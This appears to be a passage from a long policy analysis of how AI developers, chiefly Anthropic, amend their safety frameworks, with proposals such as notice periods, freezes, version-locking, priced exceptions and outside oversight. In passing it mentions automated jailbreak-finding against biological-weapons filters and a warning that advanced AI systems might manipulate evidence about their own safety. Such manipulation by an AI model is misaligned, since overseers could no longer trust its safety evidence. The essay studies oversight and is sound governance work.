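With eight amendments and 90-day windows, at least four would have to fall inside the windows to reject independence between amendment dates and crossings at the conventional 5 per cent level. If pressure near a threshold doubled the share of amendments in the windows from 15 to 30 per cent, a test on eight amendments would detect this only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take between 40 and 50 amendments, or at least sixteen years at Anthropic's average of about two and a half a year. About a dozen would be enough if half of all amendments fell in the windows, but an effect that large would be fairly obvious without a test.

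Pooling data across developers has limited benefit. Zhu's corpus has nineteen pairs of successive numbered or dated versions from seven developers, including eight pairs from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. An analyst would need crossing dates for the other developers under the same rule, and several of them have said little about how close their models are to a threshold. The pairs are also not fully independent, because competition and laws affect all the developers at once.

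A more promising design compares commitments within a single revision. When a developer rewrites its framework, some commitments belong to the threshold its models are approaching and others to thresholds that are far off or well behind them. If temptation drives the changes, the developer should loosen the first group more. The release calendar, the legal calendar and the general mood of the company are the same for both groups, so they can't explain a difference between them. Telling a weakening rate of 90 per cent from one of 75 would take nearly 80 changed commitments in each group. That is within reach, since Anthropic's two large revisions together changed 117 existing commitments. The test would also need coders who do not know which threshold was close, and several revisions, because commitments in the same document tend to change together.

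## Writing amendment rules that resist the pressure

A developer can make its framework harder to amend by writing limits on amendment into it. These limits should block amendments made because the commitments have become burdensome, but allow those that correct real mistakes. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart, so the rules need to work without anyone judging the developer's motives.

### A minimum, and a price for going below it

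Economists have studied this trade-off between commitment and flexibility in two settings relevant to AI developers. In Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. The strict policy stands after a small economic shock, because overruling the banker isn't worth the penalty, but after a large shock it would be, so the banker relaxes the policy.

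In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos considered a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to overspend. The person may also have a genuine need for the money that nobody else can verify, so a rule that allowed spending "for good reasons" would be useless. The paper found that the best rule is often a minimum rate of saving, with free choice above it.

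An invented example shows both ideas. A developer promises to wait at least six months if a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready. There are five equally likely situations, which differ in how long a wait the developer would have chosen in advance if it had known the facts. Once the model crosses the threshold, commercial pressure makes the developer want to wait three months less than that. In the last column, the developer may wait less than six months if it accepts a penalty that it dislikes as much as five months of delay.

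| Right wait, in months | Wait with no rule | Wait with a six-month minimum | Wait with a minimum and a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total error, in months | 13 | 10 | 6 |

Without a rule, the developer always moves too quickly. The minimum corrects most of this, but it forces five unnecessary months when the danger turns out to be slight. With the price, the developer goes below the minimum only in that case, because the price is worth paying to save six months but not four.

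Both the size of the price and where it goes matter. If the price were worth only one month of delay, the developer would pay it in four cases out of five and the total error would return to 13. If paying it benefits no one, its five months count toward the total error, which rises to 11, and the plain minimum does better.

Amador and his co-authors found that the plain minimum is best when the possible needs are spread fairly smoothly. A more complicated rule can do better when most needs are close together and a few are far from the rest, as the one-month case is here. A drafter who thinks most reasons for amending a framework are ordinary and a few are overwhelming should therefore add an escape clause.

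An escape clause that nobody has used is weak evidence that a developer kept its promise. In Lohmann's model, the central banker foresees when the government would overrule her and gives way just enough to prevent it, so the government never uses its power to overrule her. Safety staff who expect their chief executive to overrule them may likewise soften a requirement first.

### Rules about when an amendment counts

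A notice period is the time between publishing an amendment and putting it into effect. It should apply only to amendments that weaken safeguards, since there is no reason to delay stricter ones. It gives staff, customers and legislators time to object, and it stops a developer from immediately weakening a rule after seeing a test result it dislikes.

A required notice period for weakening a commitment fails if the developer foresees the threshold more than one notice period ahead, because it can then publish the change early enough to comply. It also fails if the developer decides what counts as a weakening. Zhu found that 54 of 306 changes to existing commitments strengthened them in some ways and weakened them in others, and coded these as weakenings. A framework should do the same, or developers will add a small tightening to each loosening and call the result mixed. An outsider can check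 compliance by comparing the change's effective date with the date of the first archived copy of the new text.

Under a freeze, a developer may not weaken the rules for a threshold once there is a warning that a model is close to it. The freeze therefore applies when the developer has the most to gain from amending the rules. Anthropic's warning of 10 February 2026 about its lower research threshold could have triggered such a freeze.

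The weakness is that Anthropic chose to give that warning. If being candid about a threshold freezes the policy, a developer has a reason to stay quiet. Karnofsky described a similar pressure under Anthropic's old pause promise. The trigger should therefore be an event that the developer does not control, such as a named outside evaluator reporting that it can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold, or a model reaching a stated score on a public test. A freeze also needs an end date, since a model may stay near a threshold for years. An outsider can compare the date of the warning with the dates and contents of later amendments.

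Under **version-locking**, a developer promises to judge each model by the version of the framework in force when its training began, or by a later version if that is stricter. The developer can still correct a faulty rule at any time, but a loosened rule won't apply to the model it is about to release. Without the exception for stricter versions, a developer could avoid a new safeguard by starting training before it took effect.

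This rule depends on a clear start date, and modern training often lacks one. Developers build several products from the same base model and keep training them for months. Google's updated Deep Think, for example, may have run on Gemini 3 Pro or on its successor, and a developer could pick whichever answer gave it the more convenient policy version. Outsiders cannot observe when training starts, so the developer would have to publish the date and the governing policy version, preferably when training begins and at the latest in the model's safety report.

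**Scheduled reviews.** A developer can also promise to weaken its framework only on fixed dates, such as once a year. The developer then cannot choose the timing, so an amendment just before a threshold crossing is more likely to be a coincidence. A duty to review at least once a year, like the European one, does not achieve this, because the developer can still weaken the framework between reviews.

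A fixed date may still fall at a bad time, and a developer can plan its releases around it. It also leaves mistakes in place for up to a year. This is the easiest of the four rules for an outsider to check, because checking it requires only a calendar.

### What these rules would have done to Anthropic's amendments

The table applies each rule to three of Anthropic's weakenings, assuming Anthropic would still have published them on the same days. It sets the scheduled review on 19 September, the anniversary of the first policy.

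| | Version 2.2: narrower security standard | Version 3.0: end of the pause promise | Version 3.4: harder research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually took effect | 14 May 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Next declared crossing | 22 May 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| With 60 days' notice | 13 July 2025 | 25 April 2026 | 6 September 2026 |
| With 180 days' notice | 10 November 2025 | 23 August 2026 | 4 January 2027 |
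| With yearly reviews | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2026 | 19 September 2026 |
| With a freeze | Blocked only if a warning had come first | Partly blocked from 10 February 2026 | Blocked only if the February warning still applied |
| With version-locking | Old text governs Claude Opus 4 | Old text governs models already in training | Unclear |

The 60-day notice period works best when applied to version 2.2, where it would have kept the old security standard in force for Claude Opus 4 on its release date and for 52 days afterwards. Anthropic could have met that standard, taken interim measures, or waited. If it already met the standard, which is one innocent explanation, the notice period would not have burdened it. Even a nine-day notice period would have kept the old standard in force on release day.

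Anthropic could also have published the amendment by 23 March, in time for it to take effect on 22 May. That would still have been an improvement, because Greenblatt and other critics would have had two months to object before the release instead of eight days.

A 60-day notice period would have delayed version 3.4 until 6 September, still 65 days before Anthropic declared the research threshold met. But Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 14 August and covering its models as of 15 July, would have had to use the April definition, which counted a doubling of progress if it "could" lead to further acceleration. Anthropic's answer might have been the same, though METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold even under the version 3.4 definition.

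Version 3.0 is the hardest change for an amendment rule to prevent, because Anthropic made it so early. A 180-day notice period would have kept the pause promise in force on 15 July, but not in November. Anthropic's staff had been reading drafts for over a year before the change, so the company could easily have published sooner. A freeze triggered by the February warning would have preserved the lower research threshold, which mostly required documentation. The freeze would have saved the pause promise only if it covered the entire policy, including the parts about thresholds that nobody thought were near.

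A yearly review could have made matters worse. Under one, Anthropic would have dropped its pause promise on 19 September 2026, 52 days before the crossing instead of 259. But version 3.4 would have come after the August report.

Version-locking fails for version 3.4 because the research threshold measures the company's rate of progress, not a property of any one model. Zinner notes that Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. A model's training date cannot determine which definition applies to such a finding. For thresholds of this kind, a drafter could require each Risk Report to use the definition in force at the previous one.

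None of these rules would have stopped all three amendments with a notice period most developers would accept. Sixty days' notice combined with version-locking would have stopped version 2.2 with few drawbacks. Stopping versions 3.4 and 3.0, which were made between four and nine months ahead, would require a notice period so long that it would also delay most honest corrections.

### Paying for an exception

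Developers have already written escape clauses, but the clauses are vague about what a developer must do to use them. Until February 2026, Anthropic's exception for cases where rivals were careless required it to invest significantly in making the case for regulation. Williams and Freund note that this exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. OpenAI's equivalent requires an announcement and some evidence. Neither company specified how much investment or evidence would be enough, so nobody could have said whether it had met its own requirement.

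A better clause would state in advance what the developer must do to use the exception and where any money would go. The developer might pay a sum into outside safety research, accept an independent review of the exception, or both. Money spent on research is not wasted, so this avoids the problem in the invented case, where a wasteful price made the escape clause worse than a plain minimum.

A fixed price would soon become too small to deter a company. On the earlier illustrative figures, the cost to Anthropic of a three-month pause rose about eightyfold between the start of 2025 and the end of October 2026. A price equal to the cost of a five-month delay on the first date would have equaled the cost of only about two days on the second. A price set as a share of current revenue would roughly keep pace. Public companies also have to report their revenue, so outsiders could work out how much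 was owed.

If the clause is too burdensome to invoke, the developer will look for ways to avoid invoking it, and if it isn't burdensome enough, exceptions will become routine. Outsiders can count the exceptions a developer declares, but they should also compare its actual safeguards from year to year because of the problem in Lohmann's model. If safeguards weaken while the clause goes unused, that suggests the developer is making exceptions without declaring them.

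### Proof about rivals

Clauses that depend on competitors need a standard of proof, because developers know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic's clause on its own lead requires "clear evidence", and OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has been careless, but neither clause includes an example of sufficient evidence.

The burden of proof can determine whether a developer has to wait. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is clearly ahead, and its clause requires 90 per cent confidence. If it must wait only once it is 90 per cent sure of its lead, it carries on. If it must wait unless it is 90 per cent sure that a rival is close behind, it stops on the same evidence. Drafters should therefore state what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, since it usually will be.

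Amendment rules can also list the evidence needed to show that a rival is close behind or careless. A rival could count as close behind if an outside evaluator had scored its released model within a stated margin of the developer's on named tests, and as careless if independent testers had bypassed its filters within a stated number of hours. The developer should publish the evidence when it uses the exception, and the exception should lapse once the rival fixes the problem.

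Even a precise amendment clause can help lower standards across the industry. If every developer may relax its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, that developer sets the level for all of them. A fixed minimum prevents this. Anthropic has set one for chemical and biological weapons, promising in its policy to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Outsiders can test an amendment clause by asking what the developer would still have to do if its least careful competitor had no safeguards.

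### Showing readers what changed

None of these rules works if nobody notices the amendment, and developers' own accounts of their revisions omit many changes. Zhu has some evidence that the rate of omitted changes falls as developers list more separate items (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but only weakly as the account gets longer (−0.24). With eight revisions, neither figure is precise.

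Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, and whether the change strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. California requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but the developer can do this without identifying every commitment that changed. In Zhu's sample, developers' accounts of their revisions missed 60 per cent of changes before the Californian law took effect and 67 per cent afterwards. The sample has only three revisions on one side of that date and five on the other, so this shows little about the law's effect.

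Anthropic said on its website that its April 2026 revision clarified whether doubling meant faster progress or more productive researchers, but did not mention there that the revision also replaced the baseline. Zhu's duty would have required Anthropic to list the new baseline and say whether it raised or lowered the threshold.

Redlines are a good start. Anthropic published one with five of its eight amendments, but not with version 3.0, which changed the most. Its explanation of that version did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to its legal compliance framework. Anthropic has since withdrawn three earlier versions of that framework, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

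A redline can also be hard to follow, since almost every line is marked when a developer rewrites its whole framework. Even in the short redline that Zhu traced in full, the marked text didn't show whether two of the five material changes loosened or tightened the framework. In a list of changes, by contrast, the developer can leave things out or label a loosening as a clarification. If the developer publishes both, an outsider can check one against the other.

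Keeping such a record is not difficult. When Anthropic completes or substantially changes one of its roadmap goals, it moves the old goal to a public archive with its original wording, the date it set the goal, the target date and the outcome. It could do the same for each commitment it amends in its main policy.

### Bad thresholds, quiet readings and self-amendment

The best argument against restricting amendments is that early frameworks contained many mistakes. After a year of using its first policy, Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility. It had broken a rule by running tests three days late, and it said the delay had made the tests better. A freeze is the worst option for fixing such mistakes, because it keeps a bad definition in place just when the developer has to apply it. Version-locking is the best, because a correction can apply to the next model immediately. Short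 notice periods are nearly as good.

A drafter can also make it easier to distinguish a correction from a loosening. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that developers decide how much risk they would accept and use that to help set their capability thresholds. American aviation regulators, for example, hold that failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A developer that published such a limit could change a capability threshold as long as it showed that the new one kept risk within that limit.

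A stated limit on risk would have helped readers of Anthropic's May 2026 revision, which loosened the threshold for novel weapons in one respect and tightened it in another. Without one, nobody can say whether the threshold became stricter overall. But Koessler and colleagues warn that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and that a limit gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates. A limit is probably safer as a test for amendments than as the sole basis for releasing a model.

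Strict amendment rules also make quiet reinterpretation more attractive. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without amending its framework by reading an inconvenient requirement narrowly, and a 60-day notice period for amendments would have given it more reason to do so. An escape clause helps because it lets a developer with a good reason depart from a rule openly. A framework should also treat a narrow reading as an amendment. The developer would publish any interpretation it relied on to release a model, and follow the stricter reading of an ambiguous rule until it had amended the text with proper notice. Anthropic made a similar but non-binding statement in 2024, when it said it would try to clarify ambiguities before they mattered.

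Finally, a developer can amend the amendment rule. If the rule's 60-day notice period does not cover changes to the rule itself, a developer can delete the notice period today and publish a weaker commitment tomorrow. If it does, deleting the notice period also takes 60 days, so deleting it first saves no time. A freeze needs the same protection.

No wording can prevent a developer from ignoring these rules and changing the text, but the developer would then be breaking a rule it wrote for this situation. Amendment rules work mainly because staff, customers and regulators will then treat a change as a breach when they might otherwise have accepted it as an update. The rules do little to restrain a developer if those groups would not mind a breach.

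### A checklist for an amendment clause

The questions below apply to any framework. The last column answers them for version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Question | What to look for | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| How much notice must the developer give before a weakening takes effect? | At least 60 days, with none required for tightening | None |
| Who decides whether a change is a weakening? | A written definition that counts mixed changes as weakenings | No definition |
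| Can the developer weaken a rule when a model is close to the threshold? | A temporary freeze, triggered by an event outside its control | Yes |
| Which version governs a model already in training? | The version at the start of training, or a later one if stricter, with the date published | Not stated |
| When may the developer weaken the framework? | On dates fixed in advance, or with long notice | At any time |
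| What does an exception cost? | A stated price that grows with revenue and pays for something useful | No price, though the Board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |
| What must the developer prove about rivals? | Named evidence, a rule for cases of doubt, and a fixed minimum | "Clear" or "strong" evidence, judged by Anthropic, with a minimum for chemical and biological weapons |
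| How will readers learn what changed? | A redline and a list of every material change with its direction | A changelog, with no duty to publish a redline or give directions |
| Does a new reading of an old rule count as an amendment? | Yes, and the developer publishes it | No; the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy |
| Does the clause cover promises made elsewhere? | Important promises move into the framework | No, but Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's latest voluntary steps over time |
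| Can the developer remove these protections faster than it can weaken a safeguard? | No | There are none to remove |

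## Moving the decision and the cost outside the moment

An amendment clause leaves the developer in control of the text of its commitment, so the clause works only if the developer follows it when it least wants to. Other remedies give the decision to someone with less to gain from breaking the commitment, or reduce what the developer loses by keeping it.

### Choosing a stricter decision-maker

Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), showed that a government can lower inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes it more than society does. His model includes economic shocks that a good policymaker ought to respond to. In a pared-down version, output, measured against its normal level, is

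y = π − πᵉ + u

As before, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages. The shock u arrives after that, and the banker sees it before choosing π. Society's loss is

loss = (a/2)π² + ½(y − k)²

The number k is how far above normal the government would like output to be, and it creates the temptation to inflate. The banker minimises the same loss but puts a heavier weight on inflation, A instead of a, and so chooses

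π = (πᵉ + k − u)/(1 + A)

Shocks average zero, so people expect inflation of k/A. A stricter banker, with a higher A, therefore delivers lower inflation on average. But the share of each shock that reaches output, A/(1 + A), rises with A. In this example, a = 1, k = 2 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 4 points. The losses leave out a constant that no banker can change.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Share of each shock that reaches output | Society's average loss |
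|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as society's | 2% | 50% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1% | 67% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 80% | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 8.0 |

The best banker here is about twice as strict about inflation as society. A banker who cares only about inflation does more harm than not delegating, because he ignores every shock. If the shocks were a quarter of the size, the best banker would be about seven times as strict as society.

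For an AI developer, k is the incentive to go ahead with the next release, and u is whatever the developer learns after writing its framework, such as a fault in a threshold. Early frameworks contained many faults, so the shocks u are large. That favours an overseer who is stricter than management but willing to approve sincere corrections.

Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to inflate is also tempted to take back the powers it delegated. A delegate helps only if removing or overruling it is harder than amending the promise.

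### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is probably the nearest thing to Rogoff's banker at any AI developer. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members who have no financial interest in the company. The two people who propose changes to the policy are both co-founders, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million shares for each of the seven co-founders. At the price on 30 November, each holding was worth about $24bn, so a delay that lowered the price by 5 per cent would cost each founder $1.2bn on paper. Amodei has written that the founders pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens their incentive to avoid a delay but does not remove it.

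*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, and they receive advance notice of certain major Board actions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the directors the Trust can elect and remove will make up a majority of the Board.

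The Trust therefore chooses most of the people who approve amendments, but the Board only has to consult it about the amendments themselves. If the Board weakened the policy against the trustees' advice, the trustees could replace directors, and the new Board could restore the old text. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that replacing directors is also the trustees' only way to remove the chief executive. But an amendment can take effect the day it is published, so Anthropic could release a model under the weaker text before a new Board restored the old one.

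The trustees' power to request outside reviews, added in April 2026, can work sooner. The trustees can ask Anthropic for a review of any Risk Report, although the review may stay private. They can also decide on their own that a report is redacted heavily enough to trigger the full review required for a model past the automated-research threshold. Neither power covers proposed amendments. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by letting the Trust send an amendment to outside reviewers and delaying the amendment until they reported.

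It is less clear who can overrule the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from before the listing, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust. Public investors cannot do so now, because a single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. But thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees' votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes have given up part of their financial stake in a fast release, though they still work for the company making it.

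thezvi also thinks the Trust resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body. Its members now include Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, as Anthropic has announced. He knows the case for delegation as well as anyone, but Rogoff's banker also has to see the shock. Trustees who learn about a model mainly from company briefings will struggle to tell a correction from an evasion. A veto would not have saved the 2023 pause promise if the trustees shared the view of the Board, which approved its removal unanimously.

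### Safety committees and embedded evaluators

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general recorded that the Safety and Security Committee of its non-profit parent could require safeguards and halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee does not approve changes to the Preparedness Framework, but it keeps these powers if the framework is weakened. This helps protect against a hasty amendment, provided the committee is willing to use its powers.

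Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with more access than visiting testers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed them as the first of three steps to slow AI development and committed Anthropic to that step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

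| Who oversees | Who appoints them | Who can overrule them | Can they block an amendment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees elect their successors | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | No, but they can replace most directors |
| Safety and risk committee of Anthropic's Board | The Board | The full Board | No, the full Board decides |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The non-profit's board | The non-profit's board | No, but it can halt a release |
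| Embedded evaluators | The developer, under the pledges so far | The developer, by limiting access | No, but they can warn outsiders if their terms allow it |

Embedded evaluators can reveal a crossing before the developer announces it. In the earlier invented example, the developer's largest possible gain from amending then fell from $2.4bn to $1.8bn, and the most profitable time to amend moved from one month before the crossing to six months before. Embedded evaluators would reduce the temptation to amend but encourage earlier amendments, so they work best alongside a long notice period.

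Outside evaluators face the same time inconsistency. A developer gains goodwill by inviting them while their findings are likely to be mild, and can narrow their access when the findings start to hurt its interests. Anthropic controlled the redactions when METR studied its research that autumn, for example. An evaluator would be harder to push aside if it had a contract running past the next expected threshold crossing, funding the developer could not withdraw, and the right to say publicly that its access had changed. Until developers publish such terms, their pledges are hard to assess. Anthropic (2026) plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

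### Paying before the threshold

The cost of a delay, D in the earlier condition, depends on how much work on the safeguards is left when the model arrives. A developer that finishes early has little to gain by amending its commitment.

In the earlier illustration, a three-month pause would have cost Anthropic $0.7bn at its February 2026 revenue and $4.05bn at its October revenue. Suppose that $0.5bn of work begun in February would have made the pause unnecessary. At February's revenue, the work was worth doing only if the chance of needing it exceeded 71 per cent, while at October's revenue a 12 per cent chance was enough. A fast-growing developer that plans by its current revenue will therefore start such work too late, and a developer that expects to amend its promise has no reason to start it.

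Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to counter this by setting public dates for safety work, though its goals are not binding. Five goals set in February 2026 are no longer in the Roadmap. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives their original wording.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then set no follow-up goal |
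| Start unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two started by 2 April; the first stage of one moved from 15 May to 30 September |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic counted a framework as fulfilling this on 8 July |
| Check training data and models against Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

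The last goal is the clearest success. Anthropic compared its automated system with outsiders on eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons filters. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but other testers could repeat the comparison if Anthropic shared the materials.

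Anthropic postponed the security project ten days before the deadline, saying it wanted to put the staff on broader security improvements. It met the new date but did not focus on the physical controls mentioned in the goal. A single delay of four and a half months, with a sensible reason, is only weak evidence of present bias.

The retired goal is more troubling. Anthropic had promised to check a representative sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the principles it sets for Claude. It ran the check, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely, which may be good management. But Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems at the automated-research threshold might manipulate the evidence about their own safety, and it retired the goal 22 days before telling investors that it had reached that threshold. It also admitted that it had tested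 its arguments about Claude's safety less extensively than it had intended.

The Roadmap also gave an estimated date for the threshold. Anthropic thought its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have met most of its goals by then. When the declaration came on 10 November 2026, two goals due on 1 January were still open: a central record of all critical AI development, searched by AI for signs of sabotage, and automatic investigation of attacks. A broad programme of security improvements was not due until July 2027.

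So Anthropic put some safeguards in place early but still had others to complete when its models reached the threshold. During the pre-training delay announced on 30 November, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reported. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. A developer that keeps to its schedule can still be late if its models improve faster than planned, so safeguards should be due at a set capability level as well as on a date.

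### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also forbids large developers to make materially false statements about whether they follow their published frameworks. If they materially change a framework, they have 30 days to publish the new text and justify the change. The framework must explain what triggers updates, so the state could check whether an amendment meets the developer's own criteria.

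The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding about changes. Developers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each update to a developer's safety framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The developer must give the EU's AI Office access to the full text within five business days of confirming the update. Signatories must also keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", which gives officials grounds to object if a developer weakens its framework.

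Anthropic's May 2025 amendment shows the difference. Anthropic published the narrower security standard on 14 May and released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. The Code would have required it to give the AI Office the text by 21 May, one day before the release, while the Californian rule would have required a justification by 13 June, 22 days after the release. Neither rule would have required Anthropic to delay the release.

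New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the final version came closer to California's law. The ban would have applied whatever a developer wrote in its framework, whereas a duty to follow a framework depends on the framework's current text. Illinois's SB 315 and later state laws should also be judged on whether their requirements hold regardless of what the developer's framework says.

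Anthropic has shown how a developer can limit its obligations under such laws. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate compliance framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner and says it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic can therefore weaken its main policy without changing the text that California enforces. Even a developer with only one framework could amend it and then comply with the new version.

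California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is what Anthropic earned in about six and a half minutes at its October run rate. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $2.4bn on revenue of $81bn. A fine that size is large enough to matter beside the illustrative $4.05bn pause, though it would apply to breaking the Act, not to a properly recorded amendment.

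Gallagher prefers the model of financial auditing, in which companies do not write the accounting rules that auditors check them against. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, have proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private bodies to work out the technical methods. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a safety case and whether it was adequate.

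Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that AI is changing too quickly for legislators to define good technical standards, and he considers it a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe them. He may be right about standards, but a legislature does not need to understand biology tests to require version-locking or 60 days' notice before a developer weakens a safeguard. Rules about the timing of changes would be compatible with Ball's concern and would address the weakness that remains under SB 53.

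Legislatures can change their minds as well. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

### What shareholders can enforce

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 added investors to the groups that can punish it. Companies are liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, and The State of AI argues that this makes Anthropic's warnings about its technology different from its earlier ones, which carried no such liability.

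The liability is for deception, however, and a developer that openly amends its policy deceives nobody. Disclosure therefore discourages developers from hiding that they have crossed a threshold or quietly ignoring a promise that investors relied on, but it does little to deter them from publishing a weaker policy. Shareholders may even welcome the weaker policy.

The warnings also reduce Anthropic's exposure. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company told investors its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes its warning that it "cannot assure" them of achieving its purpose. An investor who bought shares after reading this would find it hard to claim surprise if safety work fell behind.

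The same logic protects caution. NDTV Profit reported Anthropic's warning that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. Delaware law requires its directors to balance profit against that purpose, and public shareholders cannot outvote the founders if they dislike a delay. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* examines who could still make a listed Anthropic hold back its next training run. It rules out management's policy, customers, computing partners and public shareholders, leaving only the Trust. Management then delayed the next run anyway, by choice rather than because its policy required it.

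Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced that delay. Share prices move for many reasons, and the delay did not take any product off sale, but the rise is some evidence that a short, well-explained pause need not frighten investors. If so, companies have less reason to avoid one than the lost sales alone would imply.

### Slowing down together

Amodei's second step is for developers to coordinate the pace of AI progress, and his third is global cooperation. If every rival waits three months, no developer loses its lead and D falls sharply. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will provide embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants the rest to apply across the industry.

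The earlier example of two developers shows when such a pact would hold. Each gains 3 a year if both hold back, 4 if it alone goes ahead, and 1 a year once the pact has collapsed. A developer that values next year at a fraction q of this year does better by keeping the pact if

3/(1 − q) ≥ 4 + q/(1 − q)

which holds for any q of at least one third. If rivals take two years to notice cheating, q must be at least 0.58. Embedded evaluators help by shortening that period.

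The pact weakens as developers have more to gain by leaving it. If going ahead alone became worth 10, because the first company to automate its research might stay in front, q would have to be at least 0.78. Developers who expect automated research to decide the race also care less about the years after it, so q falls just as the required value rises. Joint pacing therefore has the same flaw as a single developer's promise, in that it is easiest to agree on while nobody has much to gain by leaving. Antitrust law also gives developers a respectable excuse to leave, because an agreement among rivals to slow down can look like a cartel.

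Not all the leading companies want a pact. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Anthropic has promised to publish a policy framework on pace by 15 January 2027, or explain why it decided not to. That promise commits the company to very little and is almost impossible to break.

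President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are ways for a company to check itself, but they do not specify when it should stop. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

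Signing gave the companies early credit for acting responsibly, and any burden will come later, when an auditor objects to a release that rivals are about to match. A company could then replace the auditor, narrow the auditor's task or leave the accord. The government could give way too. Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, and a president who feared losing a lead to China would find it harder to insist on a delay near a threshold than to ask for an accord beforehand. As on the flood plain, companies that expect the government to relent will prepare less, which will make relenting look reasonable.
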